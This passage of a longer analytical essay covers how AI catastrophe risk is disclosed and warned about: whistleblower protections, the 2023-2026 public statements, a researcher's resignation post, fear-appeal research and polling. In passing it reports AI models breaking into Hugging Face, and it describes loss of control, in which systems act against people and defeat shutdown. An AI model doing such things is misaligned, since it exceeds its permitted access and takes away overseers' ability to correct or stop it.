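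Buyers can sue over important false statements or omissions in a prospectus, so a company has a stronger reason to admit bad news there than in its voluntary reports, and perhaps to overstate it. But a prospectus is written for investors, which also affects what it covers. Investors have no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that ends the company's profits from one that ends human life, because either would make the shares worthless. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the original October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

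Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of "those materially affected" by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. The law also requires it to report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how it has served that purpose and the people affected.

### Employees who know first

Employees may know of a danger that their company has not disclosed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem.

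The letter asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its signatories accepted that once such a channel existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to take their concerns to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

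This order starts with the people who can act and ends with the people exposed. Most secrets that would help rivals or attackers would stay out of the newspapers, and employees would still have a remedy if the board did nothing. But the letter does not say how long employees must wait before deciding that a channel has failed, which matters if an engineer thinks a model due out in days is dangerous and the board meets only every three months.

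SB 53 has since put part of this into law. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or break the Act. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on their response, which is the kind of follow-up that was missing after Moore wrote to the campus police. SB 53 leaves out the letter's last step, because it does not protect disclosures to a newspaper.

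The final version of New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Britain, the Commons committee listed the lack of such protections as another gap.

The EU comes closest to what the letter asked for. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go public after they report a breach to the authorities and no appropriate action follows, usually within three months but in some cases six. It also protects people who go public at once if they have good reason to believe the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. An engineer worried about a release due the next day might therefore be protected in going straight to the press, provided the danger also involves a breach of the Act.

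## Public warnings of AI catastrophe: what the people warned can do

Since 2023, AI researchers and company leaders have been warning the public that AI might kill everyone. Nearly everyone who hears these warnings is exposed to the danger, but hardly any of them build frontier models or work for a government that could restrain AI companies.

### Whom the warnings addressed

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

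The sentence isn't addressed to anyone and doesn't ask readers to do anything. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the aim was to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that the others know it. A privately worried engineer may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of famous signatories makes it easier to speak. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a different reason, which was that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

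In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit the development of *superintelligence*, AI that would far surpass people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. Only governments could impose the ban, but the public could keep it in force by withholding its support for development. The proposal would therefore give exposed people a say in whether to accept the risk, even if they can do nothing to reduce it.

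The two most prominent warnings of 2026 had different audiences. One, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. It was signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement explains that, because of competition, no company or country wants to slow down alone.

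On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the public on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Current employees of AI companies publicly agreed with him. *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

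| Warning | Who gave it | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company leaders | Nobody in particular | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority |
| October 2025 | More than 50,000 people from many fields | Nobody named, though only governments could do it | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | The US government | Support work on ways to slow AI development |
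| September 2026 | One former employee, then several current ones | Everyone | Nothing specific |

Forlini complains that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no incident that a regulator could investigate, and so was more likely to cause anxiety than change. A friend who reports on the arts had asked her what to do about the apocalypse, and Coxon's post contained no answer. The complaint about advice is fair, but the demand for evidence is harder to meet, because a former employee who published internal documents could be sued and might help rival developers.

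### What one person can do

Coxon's readers could do more about some AI disasters than others. The table compares a loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them, with two other dangers: a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, and an attack that uses AI to shut down power, water or banks.

| Action | Loss of control | AI-aided pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
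|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare at home | Almost useless | Useful: masks, stored food, staying in | Useful for some weeks: water, food, cash, medicine |
| Vote or organise | Useful only in large numbers, and mainly in countries with leading AI companies | Useful in large numbers, in any country that could stockpile masks or pay for vaccines | Useful in large numbers, often through local government |
| Sue | Almost useless: too early before the disaster and too late after it | Weak: it is hard to trace a pathogen to one model | Sometimes useful: victims can often identify a utility or software company |
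| Refuse to work | Of some use to AI researchers | Of some use to AI researchers and laboratory staff | Of some use to engineers who run the systems |
| Refuse to buy | Very weak alone | Very weak alone | Sometimes useful: a customer can move to a safer bank |
| Change life plans | Possible, but few changes help | Possible, for example by living near family | Seldom necessary |

Individuals can do almost nothing to protect themselves from a loss of control over AI. A household with a tank of water is better off when the pumps fail, whatever its neighbours have done, but no household can prepare for a system that can defeat attempts to switch it off. Loss of control can also overlap with other dangers. If an uncontrolled system released a pathogen, masks and stored food might protect a family for a while, though perhaps not long enough to matter.

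AI researchers can do more than most people because companies need their work. But Anthropic can replace one researcher, and Coxon's resignation probably had more effect as news than as lost labour. Zeteo quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, offering to give up all of his shares in the company for a 1% better chance that humanity survives, but no single employee can make that trade.

Changing one's plans is also of limited use. Hubinger's figure of 10% in ten years works out to a risk of about 1% a year. For a person saving for retirement, that is roughly like earning one percentage point less interest for a decade, since each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that no one will survive to spend the money. Few people would cancel a pension because of that. A positive test for Huntington's disease is a much stronger reason to change plans. Still, some people might visit their parents more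 often, or think differently about having children.

Voting and campaigning also look useless to anyone who counts only their own safety. Suppose ten million people campaign for a law that would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, and the campaign raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign then lowers each person's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, and one campaigner's share of that reduction is 1 in 100 billion. But among 8 billion people, the campaign saves 800,000 lives on average, or about one life for every 12 or 13 campaigners. People who care about strangers therefore have a strong reason to join in. A public warning that appeals only to self-preservation may frighten many people without giving them much reason to campaign.

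### Evidence on frightening people who feel powerless

Psychologists call a message that tries to change people's behaviour by scaring them a *fear appeal*. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest review of fear appeals at the time. It combined 127 research articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people, from experiments between 1962 and 2014 (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. They had some effect even without advice on how to avoid the threat, but worked better with it. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said that the review had found "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

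This is evidence that a warning without advice can be useful. But researchers usually define a fear appeal as a message about the harm people will suffer *if they do not follow its recommendations*. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows to stop smoking, even without explicit advice. A reader of Coxon's post cannot work out a remedy in the same way, so the results may not apply to it.

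Some researchers are also less confident than Albarracín that fear never backfires. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, an article about vaccination, accepts the review's main finding but warns that threatening information can lead people to deny a risk or stop paying attention. This may be more likely when they feel unable to follow the advice. Both findings can be true, because a warning that works on average can still make a minority react badly.

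People can feel powerless because they doubt that they can do what a message asks, or because they doubt that doing it would help. Smokers may be sure that quitting would help but doubt that they can quit. A voter can easily send a senator a letter about AI but may expect the senator to ignore it. For AI, the second doubt is probably the bigger obstacle, and giving people the phone number of the senator's office doesn't address it.

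A few experiments have tested messages about AI directly. Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

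The experiments ran between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

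Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. This drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought throughout that AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

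Hoes and Gilardi give good evidence against the distraction argument, at least for a few minutes of reading. They measured beliefs about AI, not despair or willingness to campaign. Their headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, and a person who has just given up a job and shares to speak out may be much more persuasive. The REVEAL trial suggests that people can usually cope with news of a disease they cannot prevent, but its participants had asked for the news and had a counsellor. None of this research shows how the public reacts to months of warnings about a danger it can do little about.

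### Has concern become collective capacity?

The polls of 2026 show that a majority of Americans are worried, but they are much weaker evidence that the September warnings caused that worry.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | AI is developing too fast | AI is developing too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 8% |

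The February figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the May figure from YouGov (2026), and the September figure from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters asked different questions, and excluding the 16% who were unsure would raise Pew's figure to 75%. The polls therefore cannot show a small change, but they show that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast months before Coxon resigned.

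Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked more directly about catastrophe and found that, at the end of September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a lower figure two weeks earlier, but it came from a different poll, so the difference does not show that concern was rising. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

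Existing worry may also have helped Coxon's post to spread. Forlini suggests that people were ready to listen because they were already worried about jobs and data centres, and because OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face. People who think AI is moving too fast may not be thinking of extinction. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* was mainly concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

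The warnings affected what politicians said. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by September 11 dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and others proposed a special committee. The post very probably caused these calls, since they came soon after it and often in reply to it. But Solender described Congress as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage, and its leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and the AI bill its speaker planned to bring to a vote dealt only with data centres.

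Data centres may be easier to campaign about because people know where they are and what they cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. A candidate can promise to keep a data centre out of the district much more easily than to keep the district safe from a model being trained in another state.

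The September warnings cannot have caused the state laws, because California passed its law in 2025 and the Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The 2023 statement could have influenced them, but so could three years of lobbying, news about chatbots and other people's warnings. The laws show that voters' representatives can impose rules on AI companies. Most of those rules require companies to disclose risks, so they do less to prevent a loss of control than to help people find out that one is becoming more likely.

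By early December 2026 Congress had three stronger proposals before it, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law. The public warnings could have persuaded legislators to back these proposals, but so could the break-ins by AI models and the appeals for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies in the same months. Nearly the whole country heard Coxon's warning at once, so researchers have no comparable group of voters who did not hear it. Bui found a similar problem when studying pollution data that came out for every company on the same day.

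Voters also agree much more on the need for AI safety standards than on who should oversee AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% favour making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither party. A voter whose main concern is AI may therefore have no obvious candidate to support.

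Reading a warning is also much easier than acting on one. After Coxon's post, Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* asked Senate leaders for binding safety laws and gathered about 29,000 signatures. That is about one signature for every 5,000 views of the post, although many views were repeats or came from abroad, and some readers will have acted in other ways.

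The people near a chemical plant had the most success when they knew who was responsible, could judge the information, could put pressure on officials, and had time. Americans worried about AI know the companies' names and can put pressure on their government. They are less able to judge the danger because the companies hold most of the evidence. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, they may also have less time than a national campaign usually needs.

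### When the people exposed can do little

Some people would warn only those who can act. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed their request to one government, although anyone could read it. Sommer wanted to go further and hide an unstoppable asteroid from the public. Warning only those who can act keeps technical discussion among people who can use it, and some officials distrust public alarm. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

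Those most able to act have strong reasons not to. The signatories said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone, and Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Pressure from voters could change politicians' incentives, but only if voters know of the danger. A defender of private warnings can reply that a mass movement takes years to form and may produce a hasty law, whereas a well-informed official can act next week. That supports telling officials first, but it is a poor reason to tell nobody else once they have had the information for months and done little with it.

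Others would warn everyone, because people can gain some power by organising, and they cannot organise against a danger they have not heard of. By March 2026, worry about AI had brought together groups that seldom cooperate. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI, has the support of a large teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

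But most Americans were already worried in February, and Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI by December. This suggests that concern alone is not enough, and another frightening post may only add to the fear. Supporters of public warnings can answer that people also need a specific request and some reason to expect others to join in. The 2023 statement was meant to help provide that reason, and the public agreement from Coxon's former colleagues suggests that employees speak more freely when others have spoken. This answer is persuasive, but it supports better warnings than most the public has received. A post that named a bill and the committee holding it up would give readers something to do.

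Hendrycks's remark that the public deserves to know suggests a reason to warn people whether or not they can act. If people have a right to be told about a serious risk that others impose on them, they can be owed a warning even if it never changes a vote. The main difficulty is that a post that dominates the news also reaches the many people who would rather not know.

But 73% of American adults are already concerned about human survival, so silence would now spare relatively few of them from worry. It would also protect AI companies from complaints about a risk that they create. If the companies owe people a warning for this reason, they probably owe them more than a sentence. People would need to know how large the companies think the risk is and why they consider it worth taking.

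The most demanding view is that warnings are irrelevant and companies should stop imposing a risk that people can neither avoid nor accept. This follows fairly directly from Steigleder's rule against imposing risks that could kill a great many people, even when the danger appears controllable. The October 2025 statement similarly makes public support a condition of going ahead. The public does not support the present pace of development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

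But a company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful rivals, so that the people exposed are no safer. Stopping would also delay the possible benefits of AI, such as new medicines that some patients need urgently. These are serious objections to one company stopping alone, but they are weaker against an agreement that binds all the leading developers, which is why the employees asked for the tools to make one possible. The objections also do not show that anybody has accepted the risk. A developer who continues because rivals would is relying on necessity, and should say so instead of claiming the public's consent.

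Even if Americans voted clearly on the issue, most of the people exposed to the danger would have no say. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else is unable to vote for the members of Congress who may decide how fast the leading American companies develop AI. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, pointed out that as a foreign national he too depended on what the US government did. A farmer in Kenya who reads the same warning can press the Kenyan government to raise the matter with the US government, or to join an international agreement if one is ever offered.
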